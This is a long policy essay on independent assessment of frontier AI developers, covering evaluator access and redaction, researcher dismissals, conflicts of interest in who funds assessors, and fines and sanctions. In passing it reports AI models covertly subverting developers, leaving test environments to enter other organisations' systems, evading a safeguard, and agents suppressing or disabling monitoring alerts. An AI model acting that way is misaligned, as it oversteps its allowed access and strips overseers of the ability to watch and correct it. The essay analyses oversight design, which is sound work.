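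OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said that they had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. The admission shows that invited assessors can feel pressure without any threat, though it doesn't discredit the findings.

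### From September's pledges to November's pilots

The report on Hugging Face came out in late August. The following month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access and made promises about publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Of the four assessors in OpenAI's narrower November pilots, Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in the most detail.

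| | September pledge | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What an employee can see | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Length | Continuing, as one former employee understood it | Four months | Six weeks, with a follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Contact with staff | Employee-like | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
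| Redaction | Assessors control their findings | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims they will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI will supply training data, saved versions of models and records of suspicious behaviour. This access suits the claims well, because nobody could check what training rewarded by chatting with the finished model. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not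 assess.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample saved versions of the model and read the records of OpenAI's monitoring systems. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. METR will also assess the monitoring systems themselves if it and OpenAI can agree on the scope.

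Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but helping OpenAI's engineers find faults doesn't by itself hold the company accountable for them.

OpenAI says it is trying to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, argues that the assessors are getting some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A narrow scope is also more practical, because six people can't examine a whole company in four months, and a team with four specific claims to test is more likely to finish than one allowed to look at everything. Nathan Calvin, who called METR's terms extremely narrow, still considers the four pilot collaborations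 a reasonable first step.

Mowshowitz says that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the omission critics object to most strongly. OpenAI had asked for this kind of check in its September document, where one of its questions for assessors was whether a team had followed the conditions of its safety case. Transluce will at least see documents from the safety cases, but its task is to judge the tests. Whether the company keeps its commitments is also the question outsiders are least able to answer for themselves.

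The rules on talking to staff are a further obstacle for assessors. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would probably deter a nervous engineer from calling. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

Apollo can use what it hears from OpenAI employees in a publication only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team skipped a safety test. She may be wrong, or may not know that another team ran the test, so it is fair to let the company respond. But the rule also lets OpenAI decline to confirm a remark that is true and embarrassing. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer said.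 A fairer rule would let Apollo publish the allegation, without her name, next to OpenAI's denial.

Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that a truly independent investigation would not let the company set different terms for each assessor. Some variation is inevitable when assessors do different jobs, but it makes their reports harder to compare. An assessor that pushes for better terms also cannot be sure that the next one will get them.

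Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Altman's promise was vague, because employees of the same company can have very different access. A research director can probably see most safety results, while a new engineer may see little outside her own project. Assessors would do better to negotiate access to a list of the records and people they need to check specific claims, which is roughly what Apollo has for its first stage.

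### Anthropic and Faculty

Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its commercial partner, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's evaluators are supposed to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This remit is broader than that of any of OpenAI's pilots and would cover the company's conduct as well as its models.

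When Anthropic made the announcement in September, it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings. Critics of its arrangement had hardly any specific clauses to examine, unlike critics of OpenAI's. Anthropic acknowledged that the standards for access, reporting and funding were unsettled, but it could still have published its own terms, as OpenAI's assessors later did.

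Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, says evaluators are only useful "if people can trust what they report". Anthropic told Reuters that its previous outside reviewers controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluator firms while those firms learned how its models operate. If Anthropic puts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, in this second group, Faculty will have less editorial freedom than the earlier nonprofits.

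A new firm is more likely to make technical mistakes, so it makes sense for Anthropic to comment on the firm's drafts. But that doesn't justify requiring Anthropic's approval, because a company can correct errors without having the power to block the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions.

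METR has had a different arrangement with Anthropic. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. The summary covered whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly did not assess whether its behaviour followed the intended goals. METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude models left test environments and got into other organisations' systems, so Anthropic may soon face the same redaction disputes that OpenAI had over Hugging Face.

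### Who controls the report?

Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after the September pledges on publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of evaluators' reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

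The companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. They have discussed having their own employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. Either measure might protect secrets but would somewhat weaken the assessment. Staff will speak less freely to evaluators with a colleague in the room. An exclusivity rule would divide a small number of skilled evaluators between companies and make it harder for any of them to compare developers.

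Secrets and safety evidence often overlap, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, which makes redaction rules hard to design. The details of a training method, for example, may be very valuable to a competitor and may also explain why a model learned to deceive. If the developer alone decides what counts as confidential, it can remove the evidence and leave a conclusion readers cannot check. Transluce and Apollo are at least allowed to say when redactions affected their conclusions.

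OpenAI also wants some control because a description of a working attack could help criminals. Its September principles therefore give developers time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Software companies have long had similar arrangements with people who find flaws in their products, and Google's security researchers normally allow 90 days. A fixed period protects users without letting a company postpone publication indefinitely. But with a 90-day wait, the public would learn of a flaw in a model due out next month only after its release, so a regulator or the board would need to hear about it at once.

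For this reason *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and shorter or redacted versions to everyone else. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, including findings about models it can't discuss in public. The committee can delay a release, so redactions do less harm than they would if nobody with authority saw the original. But the public still has to trust the committee to act on what it reads.

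Developers also lose credibility by controlling what assessors publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists building trust as one of the company's reasons for inviting outside experts. A report that praises OpenAI will convince few sceptics if they suspect that OpenAI could have stopped a critical one. Reuters reports that developers' existing contracts with some evaluators can forbid the evaluators to publish confidential information without consent, so this suspicion is plausible.

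### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Generous written terms will not help an assessor if employees are afraid to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers it had fired had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. On 9 October it said in a longer statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. It gave no details,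 saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

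Public evidence cannot confirm either account. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and good intentions would not excuse a serious leak. But OpenAI has not said what the three disclosed, so its remaining staff can't tell what they are allowed to disclose. An engineer who hears that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR may refuse to talk to any assessor, even if the dismissal was justified. Wang said this was the message to everyone still at the company.

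Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. His worst fear did not come true, since OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month. All three still regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, and argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalled that in his last week he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after such a public commitment.

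OpenAI could reduce the damage without reopening the case. It could publish rules on what employees may tell an embedded assessor and promise not to punish anyone who follows them. If it accused someone of breaking the rules, an independent person could examine the evidence in private. The company would keep its secrets, and employees would know that someone other than their managers had reviewed the accusation.

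### Settling disputes about access

Developers and assessors will keep disagreeing about access, partly because neither can know in advance which records will matter. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce first takes a complaint about access or redactions to its contact at the company, and can then raise it with executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. This process is sensible, but everyone who hears the complaint belongs either to OpenAI or to the foundation that controls it.

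Kalkar and colleagues propose that independent verification organisations (IVOs) make a recorded request for what they need. A developer that objects would offer an alternative, and if it and the IVO still can't agree, the dispute would go to binding arbitration outside the company.

The IVO checking the unfinished safeguard might ask for every log of the model's attempts to enter other systems. The developer might object that the logs contain customers' private data. It could offer to remove the customers' names, or to let two inspectors read the originals on a company computer, and either might be enough. A summary by the team that built the safeguard would not be enough, because the IVO is checking that team's work. If the developer offered only that summary, the arbitrator could order it to produce the logs.

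A written record of requests is useful even when the developer has a decent excuse for each refusal or delay. An official who saw that a company had refused ten requests for training records and none for anything else would know to investigate those records. In the Hugging Face case, such a record would have shown when the investigators first asked for the missing transcripts and how long they waited.

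Arbitration could be too slow for a release that is a month away. If it took three weeks, the IVO would have one week to read thousands of logs. Kalkar and colleagues already complain that developers give evaluators far too little time. A deadline of a few days would help, but the arbitrator would have to understand the technology well enough to judge quickly whether an alternative was adequate.

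The procedure also includes tiered reports, which give different readers different amounts of detail. In this case, a regulator might see how the model got past the safeguard, business customers might learn which uses to avoid, and the public might read the conclusion and a list of what the IVO could not examine. Business customers need their own version because, as Kalkar and colleagues note, they rarely have the information they would need from the developer to test a system in their own setting.

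Finally, an IVO could be allowed to report "insufficient evidence". Without this option, an assessor that has seen too little must either approve the model or accuse the developer of something it can't prove, and most would probably approve. A timid assessor could misuse the finding to avoid a hard judgement, so assessors should have to say which evidence was missing and what would settle the matter. For the unfinished safeguard, the IVO might report that the logs for the last two weeks of testing were missing, and that it could not say whether the safeguard worked until it had read them.

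## Who should choose and pay outside assessors?

An assessor will find it harder to report "insufficient evidence" if the developer decides whether to hire it again. AI developers currently choose their own assessors and pay some of them directly. A developer can give its next contract to a firm whose reports cause less trouble, and other firms will notice. A fixed fee doesn't solve this problem, because an assessor that is paid the same amount whatever it finds will usually still want next year's contract.

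### Enron and the credit ratings

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Andersen could have lost its consulting work as well as the audit if it had audited Enron strictly.

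Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate securities, including those backed by risky mortgages. If one agency refused to give a top rating, the bank could go to another that would give one, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

These cases don't prove that the fees caused the bad ratings, since the agencies may have honestly misjudged the housing market. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites better evidence. Two economists compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, which is hard to explain by honest error alone.

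After Enron, Congress restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients and put auditors under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Companies went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

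### Pollution audits in Gujarat

They tested such a reform in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

The system's written rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator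 thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
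- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

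Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran repeat checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings for particulates (dust and soot from boiler chimneys) above the legal limit, but the repeat checks found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

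Under the new system that share fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Auditors under the new system still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an accurate report put those plants at the greatest risk. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. If the regulator had been unable to punish plants, more accurate reports might have changed very little.

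### Four changes in one package

Plants under the new system got all these changes at once, except accuracy pay, which began in the second year, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, the central pool or the repeat checks would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that accuracy pay improved reporting further, but that evidence doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

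They argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and still take bribes. If somebody checked the work but plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win clients through a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. A government that copied only the central pool would have no reason to expect an 80 per cent fall in false reports.

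Koivula and Tlaie want AI assessors to stop working with a company after a set period, so that the two don't become dependent on each other. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, but its auditors still filed false reports. An auditor who has to leave one plant needs another client, and a reputation for leniency helps them find one. Rotation probably works better if someone other than the company chooses the replacement.

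The pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether plants would pay a compulsory levy. The researchers also assigned auditors to plants themselves, and for only two years. A permanent administrator would face lobbying from plants and auditors, and might eventually give in.

### From chimneys to models

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in its second, enough to make a lottery practical. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and perhaps only one or two can test for a specialised danger such as help with biological weapons. Drawing lots between two assessors is better than letting the developer choose, but if one has a conflict of interest, only the other is left.

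Repeat checks are also harder to interpret in AI. In Gujarat the auditors and the engineering colleges used the same technology and standard procedures, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. If two AI assessors disagree, one may be biased, or they may have used different tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, said they are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex.

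AI overseers should be more cautious about copying accuracy pay than any other part of the Gujarat system. An assessor paid more for agreeing with a second assessor would have a reason to skip unusual tests that might reveal a new danger. A repeat check can still catch dishonesty if the second assessor first runs the same tests on the same version of the model. The second assessor can then add its own tests to see whether the first missed anything.

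AI assessors would also need a larger share of their reports checked, because they write fewer reports. If each report has a 20 per cent chance of a repeat check, an auditor that files ten false reports has about an 89 per cent chance of having at least one checked, while an assessor that files three has only about a 49 per cent chance.

There is no comparable evidence that AI assessors invent their results, and many are researchers whose careers depend on their reputations. Their bias would probably be less obvious. An assessor might choose the tests a developer prefers, or describe a serious weakness in mild language. This would be harder to prove than a false soot reading, which a second laboratory can check. In the experiment, the same firms reported differently under different rules, which suggests that an AI assessor's integrity is not enough protection.

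### How developers choose and pay assessors now

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It therefore has no fee to lose by criticising them. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support for oversight unpredictable and too small for the work that assessors will have to do.

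An unpaid assessor still depends on the developer for access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has put its assessors into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR is in the highest tier, where it has access similar to an employee's and Anthropic can't veto its findings.

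SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Starting with a small job is a reasonable way to test an assessor. But SecureBio can't know whether a harsh review would hurt its chances of getting more access, which a research group may value more than a fee.

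OpenAI also chose the four assessors for its November pilots. Mowshowitz considers them good picks, and a developer has some reason to choose respected assessors, because praise from an unknown firm would convince few people. Transluce has said it takes no payment for its pilot. Apollo Research and the others could help readers judge their independence by publishing how much of their income comes from developers, and from which ones, which would reveal nothing about OpenAI's models.

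Accenture, by contrast, is a commercial firm that Anthropic pays directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The two were already commercial partners. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and Anthropic says this experience is an advantage because it has shown Accenture how companies use AI in practice.

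Accenture also has a conflict of interest in evaluating Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If its evaluators found Claude unsafe for office work, its consultants might lose sales to customers who had planned to use it. Accenture is too large to depend on one developer's evaluation fees, but this makes little difference if its other AI business is worth much more than those fees. Arthur Andersen had a similar problem as Enron's auditor.

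Anthropic announced the partnership on 18 September, the same day the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators, whose signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Accenture appears to fail the letter's condition that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, unless its other work with Anthropic is too small to be significant. Either company could publish the value of that work without revealing trade secrets.

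The letter also says evaluators should not accept "any form of payment or other reward" that depends on their findings. Anthropic can formally meet this condition by paying Accenture the same amount whatever it reports, but a renewed contract or a higher tier of access is also a reward. The condition would be easier to apply if developers had to give reasons for dropping an assessor or refusing it more access.

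Anthropic accepts much of this criticism in principle. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports the company as saying that evaluators should have no stake in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In its September announcement, quoted by The Straits Times, Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that until then Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators. Such a mix is better than relying on one paid firm, because an unpaid assessor might publish findings that a paid one left out.

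### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pool of money to fund independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed private assessors. The law would require developers to pay for verification in advance but would not let them choose who does it. Each developer's fee would depend on how many model families it has, how much they change and how hard they are to assess. Companies that use AI built by others would pay into the pool later. American drug companies already pay similar fees, which fund the government's review of their medicines.

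A fund administrator would collect the fees, assign IVOs to developers and pay them. Neither developers nor IVOs would help govern it. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and independent accountants would audit its books every year and publish the results.

An IVO would bid for an assessment by submitting a test plan and a price. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject any bidder without the necessary expertise, staff or security, and compare prices only among the rest. It would also consider the quality of each IVO's earlier work. If several qualified, the committee could rotate assessments among them. A developer could object that an IVO had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it could not choose the replacement.

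The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the IVO finished collecting data and when it delivered its evidence, and would not need to see the findings. An IVO would earn no more for a favourable report or for finding extra faults, since paying more for faults might tempt it to exaggerate. It also could not sell advice to a developer it assessed. Kalkar and colleagues' wording of this rule might not cover a firm like Accenture, which advises the developer's customers.

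In an example with invented figures, four developers pay a total of $100 million a year into the fund. The largest pays $40 million, two pay $25 million each and the smallest pays $10 million. The administrator divides the money between the five accounts that Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

| Account | What it pays for | Invented budget |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned assessments | $60 million |
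| Protected reserve | Repeat tests and work after incidents | $20 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Reusable tests, training and grants | $10 million |
| Public reporting | Summaries of findings for the public | $3 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, audits and appeals | $7 million |

The largest developer, whose model sometimes enters computer systems without permission, now says its safeguard is ready. Three IVOs bid $2 million, $3 million and $4 million to test it. The committee rejects the cheapest bid because nobody on that IVO's team has tested AI agents, and chooses the $3 million bid. The chosen IVO reports that the safeguard blocked every attempt. A week later, a log shows that the model got past it once during a long task.

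The log meets a published condition for a second opinion, so the administrator pays the remaining qualified IVO $1 million from the reserve to repeat the tests with longer tasks. Neither the developer nor the first IVO can veto this. If the second IVO finds that the safeguard often fails, its fee and the developer's $40 million contribution stay the same. A developer that hired its own assessors could have saved $1 million by not asking for a second opinion.

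Kalkar and colleagues' committee would use its judgement to assign assessors, whereas the researchers in the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors by lottery. Using judgement makes it more likely that the assessor has the right skills, but IVOs would then have to please the committee instead of the developer. The committee could reduce this problem by deciding only which IVOs were competent and then drawing lots among them.

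The FRONTIER Act's extra assessments are a form of repeat check, but the bill does not have an independent party assign IVOs to developers. An IVO could therefore still attract clients by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did under the old system.

### Cost, fit and the administrator's power

Proper assessments cost more than ordinary ones, but the amounts are small for a frontier developer. Developers could still object to the cost, especially since some nonprofits now assess them for free. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was almost twice the average price of an ordinary audit, largely because the ordinary price did not cover the work. Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary fund to which each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they put this at $10 million to $50 million for a top company, similar to what a large American company pays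 for its financial audit. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, four times the top of that range.

A steady budget could also ease the shortage of assessors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model". A new firm is more likely to hire specialists if it can compete for work every year than if it has to wait for an invitation from OpenAI. The grants for new entrants would support it until it had a record to show the committee.

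The objection that a committee may choose the wrong assessor is harder to answer. A developer knows its own systems and may know exactly who could find a fault in them. An assessor that has worked with a company for years also spends less time learning where its records are. In Gujarat each visit took about a day, so a new auditor lost little by not knowing the plant, but a new assessor at an AI developer could spend weeks of a two-month assessment getting to know the company.

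Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, companies could give technical advice when the administrator asked for bids, and could object to an unqualified IVO. That would prevent some bad matches. But a developer might use objections to remove strict assessors or delay the work, so the committee would need to rule on them within days. The committee could let an IVO stay with the same developer for two or three years to use what the IVO had learned, provided the developer had no say in whether it stayed.

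The administrator would also have a lot of power, because nearly every IVO would depend on it for income. If it favoured lenient assessors, perhaps after lobbying by developers or ministers, every IVO would have a reason to become more lenient at the same time. The Straits Times reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

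Kalkar and colleagues would limit this power with published rules, fixed terms and yearly audits. They would also separate the people who license IVOs from those who assign the work, although the administrator would sit inside the licensing body. Putting the administrator in a separate organisation would be safer, because an IVO that angered one set of officials would not then risk losing both its licence and its income.

 

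Assessors with other sources of money provide a further check on the fund's administrator. If METR could still examine models with its donors' money and publish its findings, a lenient administrator would risk embarrassment. A law that created the fund should therefore let developers invite other assessors, but not as a substitute for the compulsory assessment.

Developers could adopt part of this system before any law required it. OpenAI and Anthropic could each pay three years of fees in advance to an independent nonprofit, and let it choose the assessors and set aside a fifth of the money for second opinions. This would be weaker than a compulsory levy, because either company could refuse to pay again after three years. But an assessor could publish a damaging report in the first year without risking the next two years' money.

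## What powers make a developer comply?

An assessor whose income doesn't depend on the developer can report honestly that a safeguard is unfinished, but the developer can still release the model. Accurate pollution audits in Gujarat led plants to pollute less, probably because the regulator could punish them. Overseers of AI developers can publish their findings, sue, fine and, in Europe, order a model off the market. A developer will take these powers seriously only if it expects overseers to use them and would lose more from that than from obeying.

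### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. What it expects to pay is the chance of a fine multiplied by the size of the fine. A fine therefore deters when:

chance of the fine × size of the fine > gain from breaking the rule

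Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion would gain $200 million by releasing its model now instead of waiting a month for a safeguard. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the most the EU can impose, would be $600 million. That fine would deter the developer only if the chance of paying it were above one in three. If the law capped the fine at $1 million, the developer would come out $199 million ahead even if it were certain to pay.

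A one-in-three chance of making the developer pay is harder to reach than it sounds, because officials have to discover the breach, prove it, decide to act and win any appeal. If they have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, the developer faces a 41 per cent chance of paying. At 70 per cent for each step, the chance falls to 24 per cent, and the early release becomes worth the risk to the developer.

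The developer may also expect a smaller fine, since $600 million is only the maximum. If it expected $200 million, even a certain fine would leave it no worse off for breaking the rule. Delay weakens the threat further, because a company that can earn 10 per cent a year on its money would value a $600 million fine due in five years at about $370 million today. The chance of paying would then have to exceed 54 per cent to deter it.

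Legislators can raise the maximum fine or give officials more staff to catch breaches. They can also let courts take away the profit from a breach on top of the fine. In the invented case, if a developer stood to lose its $200 million gain and pay a $600 million fine, a one-in-four chance of punishment would be enough to deter it.

### What the formula leaves out

A company that breaks a safety rule may lose customers as well as money, and how many it loses seems to depend on whom it harmed. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found almost no loss of reputation when companies polluted. Pollution mostly harms people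 who don't invest in the company or buy from it, so it damages trust less than deceiving investors and customers does.

A developer whose model breaks into other organisations' computers is much like a polluter, because its own customers may not have been harmed. Some may even be impressed by what the model can do. Reputational damage should be a more effective penalty for a developer that lied to its customers about safety.

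Private lawsuits can cost a developer far more than a fine, but victims first have to know who harmed them and prove the loss. Lawsuits also have a limit that the legal scholar Steven Shavell described in his 1986 article "The Judgment Proof Problem". A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has too little reason to avoid harm beyond that amount. A developer worth $100 billion would lose all of it whether its model did $200 billion or $2 trillion of damage. Fines and lawsuits therefore cannot fully deter the worst disasters, which frontier AI laws mainly address.

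An order to stop doesn't have this limit because it takes away the early month of sales directly. Officials don't need to estimate what that month is worth or wait years for payment. But an order made after the release leaves the developer with whatever it has already gained, and harm such as a cyberattack is harder to undo than a wrongful profit is to return. A mistaken order also costs the developer money immediately, which is a reason to put a deadline on it.

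A developer must also be able to obey. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's later lawsuit cites OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that can't see what its agents are doing may break a rule without weighing the gain against the fine. Large penalties may still motivate it to build better monitoring, but they won't provide the technical knowledge to do so.

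### Graduated sanctions

Regulators rarely want to impose the maximum penalty on a company that has made an honest mistake. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, proposes a pyramid of sanctions that starts with the mildest. At the base, officials try to persuade the company to comply, and most cases should end there. If persuasion fails, they send a warning, then seek a civil penalty, then a criminal one, then suspend the company's licence, and finally revoke it. When the company starts to cooperate, they return to milder measures.

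The theory draws on game theory and on Braithwaite's research among coal mine and nursing home inspectors. Some companies want to be responsible but would resent harsh treatment and might then do only the minimum. Others comply when they calculate that it is in their interest. A regulator usually can't tell which kind it is dealing with, but it can start by cooperating and see how the company responds.

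Persuasion works on a calculating company only if the company believes the regulator will escalate. Suppose an official asks a developer to delay a release for a month until a safeguard is ready. If she could later fine the developer $600 million or withdraw the model, its lawyers would have to advise the directors on that risk, and waiting might cost less than going ahead. But if she could only send another letter, the directors could release the model without risking a penalty.

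A regulator with only a drastic sanction has a similar problem. If it could only close the developer down, it would hesitate to do so over one unfinished safeguard, because hospitals, banks and government departments might rely on the company's other models. The developer would know this. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want several milder sanctions as well, which officials could plausibly use.

Escalation suits frontier AI less well when time is short. If each step took two weeks, five steps would take ten weeks, and a model due out in a month would be released before officials reached the last step. A developer that knew officials always began with a letter could also expect to break the rules once and receive only a letter. Officials need permission to start with a stronger measure when the possible harm is severe, even if the company has cooperated before.

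### What publicity can do

Publicity is among the cheapest sanctions, and there is good evidence that it can work. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it. Employers in both groups had committed similarly serious violations, so the main difference was the press release.

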